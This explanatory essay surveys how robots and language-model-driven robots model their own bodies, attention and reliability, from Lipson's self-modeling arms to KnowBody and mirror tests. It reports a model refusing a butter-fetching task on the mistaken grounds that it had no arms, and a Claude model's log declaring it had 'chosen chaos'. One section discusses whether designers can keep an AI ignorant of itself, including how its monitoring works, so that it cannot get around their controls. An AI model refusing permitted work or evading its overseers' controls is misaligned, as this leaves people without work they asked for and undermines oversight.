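Lipson's statement is reasonable if "self-awareness" means roughly what Perry calls primitive self-knowledge. But Perry's term also covers snails, and most readers of a press release would probably take "self-awareness" to mean something closer to the self-knowledge Perry gained when he looked in his cart.

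### A difference of degree or of kind?

"Primitive" and "first step" both suggest a scale, with the robots near the bottom and people near the top. Bermúdez gives the best reason to expect such a scale. He argues that if people have an ability, a normal child must have some way to acquire it, so there must be a route from simple bodily awareness to thoughts about oneself as oneself.

To use "I" with understanding, a speaker must intend to draw the listener's attention to themselves. Bermúdez argues that a speaker could have this intention before mastering the word "I", by intending to draw attention to the body that proprioception reveals. If so, a body model would supply what a child's first "I" refers to.

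But two abilities can be different even if one leads to the other. Elwood's case shows why more accuracy wouldn't be enough. Suppose a nurse tells him, "You are Elwood Fritchey." He learns that everything on the list he is holding is about him, and he can now say where he was born and write to his family. He could not have learned this from a better sense of where his hands were.

Either ability can also be absent or impaired while the other remains. Perry's chickens get by on primitive self-knowledge, probably without any thoughts about who they are. Ian Waterman lost most of the normal basis for his body schema but still knew who he was.

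A body model and a self-concept therefore seem to differ in kind, although a system could acquire the second gradually. A robot can partly pass the tests, and the humanoid of 2026 gets further on two of them than the earlier robots did. It did so by connecting its joint readings with images that might have shown another body, not by modeling its own body more precisely. More connections of this sort, to names, reports, plans and memories, would bring a robot closer to a self-concept than a more precise body model would.

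### Consciousness is a separate question

None of this settles whether a robot is conscious, that is, whether it has any experience at all. Whether it has a self-concept depends on what it represents and how it can use that representation. Lipson's word "self-awareness" can suggest either consciousness or a self-concept, which makes the two easy to confuse.

Phantom limbs show how much an accurate body model can differ from a conscious one. Metzinger describes a patient named Philip, who for years felt that his missing left arm was still there and frozen in place. When the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran used a mirror to make the reflection of Philip's right hand appear in place of the left, Philip felt the phantom move. When he closed his eyes, it froze again. Philip felt an arm and the 2006 robot did not, although the robot's model matched its actual body better than Philip's did.

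Metzinger also separates the two questions. He treats awareness as something further that the 2006 robot lacked, and he lists ten constraints for it in his full theory. He also thinks consciousness can occur without a self, as in some mystical experiences where people report losing the sense of being someone.

Gallagher points out that building a minimal self in a robot would mean dropping the requirement that the self be a conscious subject of experience. A self can be defined that way, but the definition can easily become too weak. Gallagher describes a robot by Jun Tani (1998) that compared its predictions of the world with its sensor readings. It ran smoothly while the two agreed, but had to take its own state into account when they conflicted. Tani regarded this as the robotic equivalent of self-consciousness. On this view, the self appears only when predictions and readings conflict,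 so the 2022 arm had a self whenever its cameras showed that a motor had failed.

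## Do control demands extend self-modeling from the body to the controller?

The body models of the 2006, 2022 and 2026 robots leave out the planner. Some researchers expect later systems to model that part of themselves too, for the same reasons that made the body worth modeling. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Modeling the body pays because the body is uncertain, can change and affects what the robot's actions achieve.
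2. As tasks get harder, the system's own computation also becomes uncertain, changeable and relevant to success.
3. Capable systems will therefore come to model their own computation as well.

Lipson's research has moved in this direction. In 2019 he described his robot arm's ability to imagine itself as "on the path to machine self-awareness", and Evarts reports that the next aim was to learn whether robots can model their own minds. An earlier talk abstract published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011) describes machines that reconstruct both their own shape and their own behavior, and so need fewer physical experiments.

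A robot could control its body better in some cases if it could predict how long its own computation would take. Suppose the two-link arm has two seconds to choose a posture that will stop a rolling ball. A quick search always finishes in time, and its postures work 70% of the time. A thorough search finds postures that work 95% of the time, but it takes one second when the processor is free and three when the camera software is using it. If both cases are equally likely, the thorough search stops the ball in only 47.5% of attempts, so an arm that can't tell which case it is in should always use the quick one. If the arm could predict how long the thorough search would take, it could choose the better search each time and stop the ball in 82.5% of attempts. That prediction would be a very simple controller model, containing a single number.

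### One controller that models another

*Towards Self-reflecting Machines* (Zagal and Lipson, 2011) describes a robot with two controllers, an idea they had presented in *Self-Reflection in Evolutionary Robotics* (2009). An innate controller turns sensor readings directly into movements. A reflective controller observes the innate one and learns a model of its behavior. It cannot access the innate controller's internal workings, but it can add filters that change what the innate controller receives.

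Scientific American's *Automaton, Know Thyself* describes a version in which the innate controller chased moving dots of blue light and avoided red ones. The researchers then reversed the rewards. The reflective controller made red dots look blue and blue dots look red, so the innate controller's old behavior now made the robot chase red dots and avoid blue ones. The robot adapted after four to ten physical trials, compared with thousands for the usual evolutionary methods.

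The saving probably occurs for the same reason as in planning with a body model. With a model of the innate controller, the program can work out how the controller would react to a filter before the robot moves. But this example is easy because there are only two colors, and a program that tried swapping them would have succeeded without a model.

The designers also built in this arrangement by splitting the program into an innate controller and a reflective controller that modeled it. Nothing modeled the reflective controller. It treated the innate controller as just a system it could observe and influence, and the same approach works on another robot's controller. Lipson's team had one robot watch another spiral towards a light until the observer could predict the other's movements well enough to lay a trap in its path.

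### A copy of the controller in a simulator

The roboticist Alan Winfield gives robots a simulation of themselves, including their controller, and of the people or robots around them. According to Robohub, a "consequence engine" uses this simulation to evaluate how each possible next action would affect the robot and others, then inhibits actions with bad consequences. The engine runs alongside the ordinary controller, which still drives the robot. Designers decide what counts as bad, which might mean unsafe, unethical or forbidden by a safety standard.

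The simulation has to include the controller because the robot will keep reacting after its first move. Suppose a robot in a corridor could step left to let someone pass. A model of the body alone would predict that the step will take it clear of the person. But if the left wall is close, the robot's obstacle avoidance will then steer it back to the right, into the person's way. Only a simulation that includes the obstacle avoidance can predict this.

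Here, too, engineers built the model in; it didn't arise in training. They could make it exact because a program, unlike a leg, can be duplicated perfectly. The model is still incomplete, since the simulated robot has no consequence engine. If it had one, that engine would need its own simulator with another engine inside, and so on without end, so a robot's model of its controller has to omit or simplify something.

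### Attention as a limb

The psychologist Michael Graziano makes the most direct argument for extending self-modeling from the body to the controller. His argument concerns attention, the process by which the brain handles a few items deeply and neglects the rest. In *The attention schema theory*, Graziano and Webb (2015) reason that the brain has to control its attention, which is complex and variable, and that efficient control requires an internal model. They conclude that the brain almost certainly has a model of its own attention, which they call the attention schema. *Illusionism Big and Small* compares this model to the body schema. It describes attention as a "virtual appendage" that moves around and grasps objects in its own way, so the brain may need a model of it just as it needs a model of the arm.

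Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, tested whether such a model helps. Their agent, a small neural network, played catch on a 10-by-10-pixel grid. A ball, shown as one black pixel, fell from the top row to the bottom in ten steps, and the agent had to move a paddle under it. At every step, each other pixel had a 50% chance of turning black, which hid the ball. The agent's attention was a 3-by-3-pixel window that it could move, and the picture was clear only inside this window. A second grid showed only the window's position and served as the attention schema.

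At each of ten steps, the agent gained half a point if the ball was in the window and lost half a point if it wasn't. Agents trained with the second grid scored about 3.5 points out of 5, which means they kept the ball in the window for about 8.5 steps. Agents trained with the second grid blank scored about 0.4 points, or about 5.4 steps. This is a large difference, considering that the main grid already showed the window's position as the one patch without noise.

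Information about its own attention helped the agent, but the researchers supplied that information through the second grid, which was always correct and showed only the window's present position. The grid was closer to a robot's joint-angle reading than to a body model. Wilterson and Graziano acknowledge that the agent had to learn anything predictive about its attention for itself.

### When the agent has to build its own schema

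Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema in controlling visuospatial attention*, removed the ready-made schema. In their version of the game, the second grid contained a black square that the agent moved separately from its attention window. The agent could ignore the square, because it earned points only for following and catching the ball.

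It didn't. These results, converted from the average scores, are for the game with 50% noise:

| | Steps with the ball in the window (out of 8) | Balls caught |
|---|---|---|
| Agent moves the square as it learned to | 7.7 | 93% |
| Same agent, but the square moves at random | 4.9 | 49% |
| Agent trained without a square | 3.6 | 29% |
| Square always copies the window | 7.7 | 94% |

The researchers then trained another network to work out which of 64 positions the window was in from the square alone. It was right 61% of the time. Some of this accuracy didn't depend on what the square had learned, because the square started in the same place as the window and both moved down one row per step. Even when the square moved at random, the network was right 40% of the time, so the learned movements account for the other 21 percentage points.

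The square never became an exact copy of the window, yet the agent did as well as one with a perfect copy. It needed only partial information about its own attention because it could also use the main picture. A network could locate the window 60% of the time from the picture alone, and 81% of the time from the picture and the square together.

The square helped most at intermediate levels of noise. With no noise, the agent could see the ball anywhere, and with 100% noise, the window was obvious because everything outside it was black. This fits the argument from the body well, since a model of attention helped most when the agent couldn't easily tell where its attention was. The fit isn't perfect, because the square still carried some information about the window at 100% noise, where the agent barely needed it.

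Of the experiments described here, this one gives the best evidence that a system can learn to track part of its own processing without being rewarded for it. But Piefke and colleagues made this easy by giving the square the same size and the same three moves as the window, and by starting it in the right place. They also removed the memory of earlier frames that the 2021 agent had, and they suggest that an agent with a memory or a larger network might depend less on the square. The agent may have used the square to keep track of the window's position, as a reader uses a finger to keep their place on a page.

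A model of attention could also have a social use. Graziano and Webb give the example of a tourist on safari who notices that a lion is paying close attention to them and gets back in the car. *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* predicts from the theory that an agent can use the schema of its own attention to infer what other agents are attending to, and so coordinate with them better. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adapted the same design. Its networks learned to predict their own final pattern of attention while learning a task, and they became better than ordinary networks at judging other agents' attention and at cooperating. However, self-prediction was one of the training goals here.

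### A code for the agent itself

Schmidhuber argued in 2015 that a representation of the agent should arise from data compression. He considered an agent with a network that learns to predict everything the agent does and senses. Good predictions shorten the record of the agent's experience, because the network has to store only what it failed to predict. The agent takes part in every event in the record, so the network would save space by forming an internal code for the agent and reusing it.

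For instance, a network could store the two-link arm's lengths separately with each of 1,000 camera images, which would take 2,000 numbers. If it stored the lengths once and reused them for every image, it would need only two.

Gravity and the camera also take part in every event, and compression favors a short description of anything that recurs, whether or not it is the agent. Something that never changes may not need its own code. A network could build a fixed arm length into all its predictions without any element that stands for the arm. A separate code becomes useful when the agent changes or has to be told apart from others like it. Schmidhuber's argument is therefore stronger for a robot that swaps bodies, or one that works beside identical robots, than for a robot alone with an unchanging body. The argument is also purely theoretical, so there is no measured gain to report.

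### A robot that stops when it is unsure

Technische Universität München's *"Self-reflective" robot recognizes its limitations* (2026), an announcement from November, describes a robot, controlled by a vision-language-action model, that stops and waits for help if it is unsure how to proceed. A researcher then works through the movement with the robot, and the system trains on the new data. Choosing training cases this way reduces the amount of training by up to 20%. The system stores each new skill in an adapter, a small added network, so learning it doesn't overwrite earlier skills.

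Two papers from the same group explain how a controller's uncertainty can be measured and how the right adapter can be found. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, train two copies of a controller on the same data in different orders. Each copy produces a movement by starting from random numbers and adjusting them in small steps. At each step, the program compares the adjustments that the copies propose, v₁ and v₂, and calculates

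s/(1 − s) × |v₁ − v₂|²

where s rises from 0 at the start towards 1 at the end. The uncertainty score is the average over all the steps. A difference of 2 between the copies counts as 4 halfway through (s = 0.5) but as 36 near the end (s = 0.9), when the movement is nearly settled.

Both copies should have learned similar responses to situations that the training data covered well, and they are more likely to differ in other situations. The 2006 robot's program applied the same idea to candidate bodies instead of candidate controllers.

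In simulated and real tests, the score distinguished failures from successes with an average accuracy of 72%, compared with 64% for the best alternative and 50% for guessing. On three real tasks, the researchers also used it to choose which human demonstrations to collect. After 150 demonstrations, the robot succeeded 47% of the time, while the best other selection method led to 39%. These gains are useful, but a robot that relied on this score would still miss many of its failures.

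In *CLARE*, Römer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train small networks for each task to reproduce the controller's internal activity during that task. In a new situation, the network that reproduces the activity best indicates the most similar task, and the system activates the adapter linked to it.

The announcement calls the robot "self-reflective", which is fair if the word means that the system estimates its own reliability. But a disagreement score doesn't predict what the controller will do and is unrelated to the controller's goals. The designers added both the score and the networks that choose the adapters.

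### Did the models arise, or did people add them?

Here are the systems and proposals side by side:

| | What it models | Where the model came from | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zagal and Lipson | Behavior of the innate controller | Learned by a second controller that designers added for the purpose | 4 to 10 physical trials instead of thousands |
| Winfield | Body, controller and nearby agents | Built by engineers | Can reject a harmful action before trying it |
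| Wilterson and Graziano | Position of the attention window | Supplied as an input | Ball in the window for 8.5 steps instead of 5.4 |
| Piefke and colleagues | Position of the attention window, roughly | Arose in training, using a square that designers supplied | 93% of balls caught instead of 29% |
| Schmidhuber | The agent | Predicted to arise | Shorter records, in theory |
| Munich robot | Reliability of the controller in a given situation | Added by designers | Up to 20% less training |

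Only one of these models arose in an experiment that wasn't designed to produce it. Researchers also set out to produce most body models, which weakens the precedent. In the 2006 experiment, and in those by Chen and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues, the researchers made predicting the body the program's goal. These experiments show that a program can learn a useful body model when given that goal, but not that a body model appears by itself because it would improve performance at something else.

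The sensors and the training target also determined what each model contained. The 2019 arm's model covered only the hand, and the 2022 dynamics model did not separate the robot from the floor. A model of the controller would probably be just as narrow. The arm that has to stop the ball needs to estimate its planning time, but improving at that task doesn't require it to learn anything else about its planner.

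Some capable controllers, such as those of robots that adapt while they walk, have no separate body model. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that simple organisms with few tasks can "get away with" one large behavioral model, while organisms with many tasks benefit from a separate self-model. The adaptive walkers do only one thing, so they may be comparable to the simple organisms. But the evidence that the benefit grows with a robot's degrees of freedom concerns models of the body, so it is little help in judging whether a robot with many tasks would also benefit from a model of its controller.

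A defender of the precedent can reply that it doesn't matter who adds a model. Engineers added an uncertainty score to the Munich controller because it performed better with one. If self-models help, people who compete to build good robots will keep adding them, and control demands will have produced self-models through the engineers. This is a good reply for predicting what future robots will be like. It doesn't help predict whether a system will acquire a self-model against its designers' wishes, since those designers could leave it out.

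The other reply is that controllers may form implicit self-models even if nobody adds a separate one. Controllers for the two-legged robot Cassie came to encode in their memory physical properties of the robot's body that nobody had given them. Some evidence suggests that controllers also encode their own reliability. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that the internal states of vision-language-action models differ between successful and failed attempts. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a predictor trained on such internal states was a better guide to when the robot should ask for help than the spread of the controller's action probabilities.

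These controllers therefore seem to contain information about their own likely failures, but they make poor use of it. According to Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, the controllers tend to carry out erratic movements confidently in unfamiliar situations instead of stopping or asking for help. The robot could act on the information only with an extra component trained to make it usable.

Some of this information may also be about the scene and not the controller. A strange pan on the table might make failure more likely for any controller. But unfamiliarity can't fully explain failure, because robots often succeed in unfamiliar scenes. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) found that failures coincide with a run of unfamiliar observations and high uncertainty about the next action, and used both signals to predict failures without any examples of them. A controller's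 uncertainty about its next action depends on the controller as well as the scene.

### Is a controller as unpredictable as a body?

The argument from the body applies only if a system's computation becomes uncertain and changeable as a body does, and in many robots it doesn't. A leg can wear out or break, but a trained network with fixed weights doesn't wear, and a controller that issues commands 100 times a second takes the same time over each one. A robot would learn little by modeling such a controller.

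A program can also learn what it will do by running itself, which is easier than learning a model and can't damage the robot as a physical test can. The two-link arm doesn't need a second program trained to imitate its planner, because it can run the planner on a new target and look at the answer, much as Winfield's robots run a copy of their controller.

The assumption is more plausible when running the computation is slow or can't be undone. If planning takes three seconds and the ball arrives in two, an arm that has to plan to find out how long planning takes will miss the ball. A system that works on a task for a day would lose even more time learning by trial that it can't do the task. The controller may also change, as the Munich one does whenever it gains an adapter, which makes earlier estimates of what it can do out of date. Attention is inherently hard to track because a system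 that attends to one thing loses information about the rest.

The presence of other agents gives a robot a reason to model its own controller, one with no close parallel in modeling the body. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* makes this argument for self-prediction, and it fits the results on attention and cooperation. But a robot alone on a factory floor wouldn't have this reason. The theorems about capable agents don't provide one either, because they concern models of the environment and not of the agent's choices.

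So the second step of the argument holds for some computations but not others. It is strongest for modeling a few specific quantities, such as planning time, the focus of attention and the chance of failure, which is much less than a general model of how the system makes its choices.

### Can an AI system stay ignorant of itself?

Designers might want an AI system to have little or no information about itself, perhaps to make it harder for the system to get around their controls. Kwiatkowski and Lipson warned in 2019 that self-awareness in machines "implies some loss of control".

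The 2006 robot's program and Cassie's controllers both picked up facts about the robot's body that nobody had given them. This suggests that training may put a fact about a system into that system in some form if the fact affects how well it does its task and it can observe the effects. Designers who want to keep such a fact out have to consider what the system can sense and what its training rewards, as well as what they tell it.

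The designers could instead make the fact irrelevant. If the arm always had one second to plan and always used all of it, an estimate of its planning time would be useless. But removing the need for a separate model doesn't always remove the information. In the game with 100% noise, the agent hardly needed the square, because the picture already showed where its attention was. And a controller that has always had one second to plan may have that second built into everything it does, without a part that represents it. To establish that a system was ignorant, the designers would have to probe its internal states and test whether changing them changed its behavior, because a system can hold the information without having a self-model component.

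A controller without a usable estimate of its own limits is also risky, because it tends to keep going when it should stop. A designer might reasonably give a system a measure of its own reliability while withholding other facts about it, such as how its monitoring works. This looks possible, at least for simple systems, because the existing models are narrow. The Munich uncertainty score, for example, can stop the robot without containing anything about who built it or what it is for.

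The inference is weakest in going from useful information about one part of a system's processing to a general model of the controller that the system can apply to new questions. Piefke and colleagues' agent learned to track where its attention was because this helped it catch more balls. The task offered no comparable reward for learning why it moved its attention as it did, or what it would do in a different game. To have a self-concept, the agent would also have to represent the attention as its own and connect it with goals and a past. A harder task might require some of this, but only if those particular facts affected performance.

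## What do robots run by language models know of their own bodies?

The self-modeling robots of 2006, 2022 and 2026 had models of their bodies but no language in which to describe themselves. A language model that directs a robot has learned from an enormous amount of text in which people describe themselves, and from plenty about robots, but it has no experience of the particular body it now directs.

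### From text to movement

A language model outputs text, so other software has to turn that text into movement. In the simplest arrangement, engineers write a prompt that describes the job and lists the available commands. The robot sends the model a camera image, the model picks a command, the robot's ordinary controller carries it out, and the cycle repeats with a new image. Spinelli and Martins (2026) ran a small wheeled robot this way in *Embodied GPT-5.1*. GPT-5.1 could make it drive forward or backward for a number of seconds, or turn by a number of degrees.

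A humanoid robot usually needs three layers of control. A vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) interprets the instruction, a vision-language-action model turns the resulting plan into movements, and a fast controller coordinates the whole body. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) left out the vision-language-action model and connected OpenAI's GPT Astra to a Unitree G1 humanoid through a library of ready-made skills, such as walking to a place, picking something up and opening a drawer.

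The robot first explored an unfamiliar kitchen, and Astra used the recordings to build a simulated copy of the room. When someone later asked for their medicine, the robot used stored images to find the correct drawer, opened it with its right hand and handed the medicine over. Huh and colleagues present this as a demonstration, and they did not train the controllers further for it.

Everything Astra learned here was about the kitchen. It chose which of the robot's hands to use, but the skill library already included left-hand and right-hand skills. If somebody shortened the robot's forearm by 10 cm, Astra could still issue the same command to pick up a carton, and the skill's own visual feedback and retries would have to correct for the shorter arm.

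### Wheels, stairs and missing arms

A language model's ignorance of its robot's body is easier to see when the model has no ready-made skills suited to that body. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), from the company Andon Labs, tested language models running a wheeled robot on six office tasks built around delivering butter. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of its attempts, while people operating the same robot remotely completed 95%. Newer models may do better.

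These scores don't measure knowledge of the body very well, because they also reflect unrelated failures. For instance, all the models failed to notice that a customer had left their desk. Two mishaps are more informative. During testing, a model drove the robot down stairs, and it began to avoid stairs only after the researchers told it that the robot had wheels. Llama 4 Maverick refused to fetch butter because it had no arms, although the researchers had explained in the prompt that people would put things on its tray.

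Sharrock and colleagues point out that nobody could list every such limit in a prompt. Describing a limit wasn't always enough either, because a model sometimes drove closer to the stairs to photograph them as a warning, misjudged the movement and went over the edge.

### What Gemini inferred from its sensors

*Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model–Driven Robots* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could work out what body it had. Gemini 2.0 Flash received readings from a wheeled robot as it explored a room for three and a half minutes, including camera images, position, speed, acceleration and the distance to the nearest obstacle in each of eight directions.

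At each step, Gemini had to describe its surroundings, what kind of thing it was, its size and how it moved. It always had to give an estimate, even when it had little information. It also received a summary of its earlier answers. The prompt avoided robotics terms, calling sensors "sources of information", and its example answer described a blue flying whale.

A second use of Gemini 2.0 Flash graded the answers from 0 to 5:

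| Question | Average score |
|---|---|
| How does it move? | 3.37 |
| What kind of thing is it? | 3.27 |
| How big is it? | 3.14 |
| What are its surroundings? | 2.59 |

Gemini first answered that it was a "static sensing unit", which scored 0. It soon settled on a mobile indoor robot, which scored about 4. A score of 5 required the product's name, the Mecabot Pro, which it could not discover by driving around.

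The size score overstates Gemini's accuracy because the grading rewarded plausibility. Gemini's average estimate was 24 cm long, 34 cm wide and 34 cm high, while the real robot is about 54 cm long, 58 cm wide and 23 cm high, so the errors were between 41% and 56%. A planner that relied on these estimates would try to drive the robot through a 45 cm gap, and the robot would get stuck.

The researchers then removed one source of information at a time. Without the summary of earlier answers, the scores jumped between 0 and 5 from one step to the next, especially for movement. Without the camera, the identity score fell to 1.66, and Gemini often described itself as an inspection drone hovering in place. Removing any other sensor made little difference, probably because the remaining ones supplied much the same information.

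The model could have given many of the correct answers using only what it had learned from text about robots. Few things besides robots produce a stream of accelerations and obstacle distances, and pictures taken from near the floor narrow the possibilities further. A person who had never seen the robot could reach the same conclusion from a printout of the data. The model's size estimates also fit this explanation, since they were wrong for this robot but would be reasonable for many other small ones.

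The researchers' statistical analysis also suggests that Gemini's answer about how it moved was influenced by its answer about what it was, with little influence in the other direction. They attribute this to the model's "vast pre-trained knowledge" of the world, and note that an infant has to start from movement instead.

A separate mapping program also drove the robot, so Gemini never gave a command and observed the result. Its task would have been the same with another robot's readings. A useful control would be to give the recording to another copy of Gemini and ask what kind of machine made it. If the scores were similar, the study would have measured how well Gemini identifies robots rather than whether it recognizes itself. The researchers tested only one robot and suggest trying others. A robot with an unusual body, such as one that always drifts to the left, would be the most informative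 because Gemini could rely less on text about typical robots.

### Sitting down on nothing

In *HumanCLAW*, Siyao, Gu and colleagues (2026) had nine vision-language models control a simulated humanoid. Each model had to find an object in a house and walk up to it, and in about half of the 1,218 episodes also sit on it. Every half second, the model chose a skill such as walking, turning or sitting, and other software produced the movement. The body could bump into things but couldn't fall over, so poor balance couldn't explain a failure.

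The best model, Gemini 3.1, found the target in 64.9% of episodes, reached it in 42.4%, and sat on it in 16.8% of those that called for sitting. Across all nine models, about half of the episodes failed because the model never found the target, most often because it searched the house poorly. When a model found the target but failed to reach it, it had arrived without stopping in 20% of cases, kept trying to walk while jammed against an obstacle in 14%, and stopped too far away in 30%. When a model reached a seat but failed to sit on it, it had lowered the body where there was no seat in 58% of cases.

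Siyao and colleagues conclude that the models lack "embodied self-awareness". But the models received only first-person images and a written history, with no joint or contact readings. A person who could neither feel nor see their legs would also have trouble finding a chair. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. Repeating the test with joint and contact readings would show how much of the problem it explains.

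Spinelli and Martins found some evidence to the contrary. Their robot, run by GPT-5.1, had to find and touch a toy penguin. In one run, the penguin was slightly to the left and disappeared from view as the robot drove forward. GPT-5.1 inferred that the toy was now "off to our left" and turned that way. The model had correctly predicted how its own movement would change the view, but this required no information about the particular robot, since the same prediction holds for any camera that moves forward past an object. The robot touched a penguin in four of five trials. In the fifth, it got stuck on a table leg that it had no sensor to feel.

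In *ENACT* (2025), changing a robot's color had no significant effect on two models' performance, even when the color changed in every frame. The researchers suggest that the models' understanding of interaction doesn't depend on a particular appearance. The same result could also occur if the models largely ignored the robot's body.

### A body model that GPT-6 can consult

*Know Your Body* (Lou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes KnowBody, a system that gives a language model a model of the robot's body to consult. The system connects GPT-6 to a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper and a wrist camera. GPT-6's weights stay fixed, and the system stores everything it learns in separate records.

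The body model starts from one recording of the arm putting bread in a basket, which is not one of the test tasks. For each movement in the recording, the program compares how far the gripper moved with how far stationary points shifted in the wrist camera's image. It fits the relation

depth × shift in the image ≈ J × movement of the gripper

where J is a table like the Jacobians that Li and colleagues' robots learned. If moving right makes the table slide left in the image, an object at the right-hand edge will come to the center when the gripper moves right. GPT-6 can ask which way to move and then choose how far.

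The arm learned only part of its body this way. The researchers supplied the order and geometry of its joints, and the fingertip positions came from separate measurements.

The body model also accounts for tools. GPT-6 understands that writing requires the tip of a pen to touch the paper, but the arm takes commands for the position of its hand. The program converts one to the other:

hand position = desired tip position − offset from hand to tip

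If the pen's tip is 12 cm straight below the hand, the hand must stop 12 cm above the paper. If the hand tilts by 30°, the tip moves 6 cm to the side and is only 10.4 cm below the hand, so the program has to rotate the offset before subtracting it. If the pen slips 1 cm up into the grip, the old offset leaves the tip above the paper. KnowBody stores the pen's offset as a temporary fact, so a new grip doesn't change the permanent model of the fingers.

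The system returns "unknown" when it has too little evidence to answer a question about the body, whereas Gemini, in the wheeled robot, had to guess.

KnowBody revises its permanent estimates only between attempts, after checking them against new data. A revision can also change what earlier measurements mean. Suppose the system has learned that an apple stays still if the finger stops more than 1 cm away. If the finger turns out to be 0.5 cm longer than estimated, all the recorded gaps were 0.5 cm too large. The program recalculates the gaps and withholds the rule until it passes a new test.

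Lou and colleagues compared KnowBody with GPT-6 running the same arm through OpenAI's standard Codex software. They also measured the number of rounds, or decisions by the model, in successful attempts:

| Task | Codex | KnowBody, learning off | Average rounds, learning off | Rounds in first success, learning on | Rounds in fifth success, learning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy duck in a box | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 15.3 | 17 | 10 |
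| Push an apple onto paper | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 20.7 | 19 | 9 |
| Write a digit | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 45.3 | 45 | 32 |
| Pour water into a bottle | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 67.0 | 71 | 48 |

Overall, KnowBody succeeded in 12 of 16 attempts and Codex in 4 of 16. A difference that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. But Lou and colleagues tested KnowBody as a whole, which also includes better-organized records and a separate check on whether each step has worked. When Siyao and colleagues removed a similar check from their system, the share of episodes in which the humanoid reached its target fell from 27% to 2%. To isolate the benefit of the body model, researchers would have to remove it and leave the rest of KnowBody in place.

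On all four tasks, the fifth success with learning on took fewer rounds than the average with learning off. Some of this improvement may come from learned rules about objects rather than a better body model. The counts also leave out failed attempts.

### Fluent descriptions, poor evidence

The tests in an earlier section showed that an accurate body model doesn't give a robot a self-concept. Conversely, language models can write pages about themselves, but those tested in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* mostly failed to match joint angles to a visible body.

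In an extreme example at Andon Labs, a robot's battery was running down and its charging dock had stopped working. Claude Sonnet 3.5, which was running the robot, filled its log with a diagnosis of docking anxiety, the lyrics to a musical and lines such as "SYSTEM HAS ACHIEVED CONSCIOUSNESS AND CHOSEN CHAOS". The log also repeated the battery's actual charge and voltage, which came from the robot. The rest resembled jokes and films about robots, and none of it helped with docking. Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce this behavior in newer models.

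*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, 2026) separated description from evidence more carefully. Eight vision-language models each steered a simulated body whose color they couldn't see directly. Each had to find a mirror, work out its body's color and go to the matching cube. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with 90% correct.

The controls make that 90% score look less impressive. Without the mirror, Claude still named a color for itself in every run, and it chose the right cube 52% of the time. It had no visual evidence of its color, so it must have guessed or used some unintended clue, and it may have done the same in some of the runs behind the 90%. When the researchers restored the mirror but the prompt misstated the body's color, Claude's score fell to 14%, although the mirror came into view in every run.

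A correct self-description didn't always lead to the right action either. In the test with the false statement, Gemini 2.5 Flash named its true color at some point in 95% of runs but went to the right cube in only 33%.

### Would the description change if the body model did?

In most current designs, the language model and the body model are separate. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* lists a language-model planner, which improves through reflection and feedback on its actions, and a separate body model, which improves through proprioception and self-modeling.

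KnowBody comes closest to connecting them. GPT-6 can look up the position of the pen's tip and use it in its reasoning, so it could also describe that part of its body from measurements. But the designers built the connection and told GPT-6 in the prompt that it is a robot policy. If they sent its questions to a different arm's body model, GPT-6 would treat that arm's measurements as its own, at least until the pen missed the paper.

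An experiment could test for such a connection by changing the body model and the robot's other information separately. Take the two-link arm, which can reach 60 cm, and suppose a language model directs it with the help of a learned body model. The researchers ask whether it can fetch a jar 55 cm away. If the model's description of itself draws on the body model, its answers should follow this pattern:

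| What the researchers change | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes |
| They cut 10 cm off the forearm and let the robot relearn its body | No |
| They shorten the forearm only in the body model | No, although the arm could reach |
| They shorten the forearm in another robot's body model | Yes |
| They state falsely in the prompt that the forearm is short | Yes, after checking the body model |

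The third row is the most important because it tests whether the language model uses the body model. After a real cut, the language model could instead learn about the damage from a few failed reaches. But if the researchers edit only the body model and question the language model before the arm moves, a changed answer must come from the edit. The fourth row tests whether the system distinguishes its own body from another robot's.

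The robot should also be able to update its self-model from what people tell it. If an engineer fits a 5 cm extension to the hand and mentions it in conversation, the robot should allow for the extra length the first time it reaches for something.

KnowBody could probably pass much of this test, because GPT-6 can look up the relevant numbers. A pass would be more surprising from a system with no built-in way to look them up, such as a single network that both moves an arm and answers questions about it. Researchers could apply the test for an implicit body model to such a network by altering the internal state that encodes a limb's length and checking whether its answers change as well as its movements. If only the movements changed, the network would not be using its body model to describe itself.
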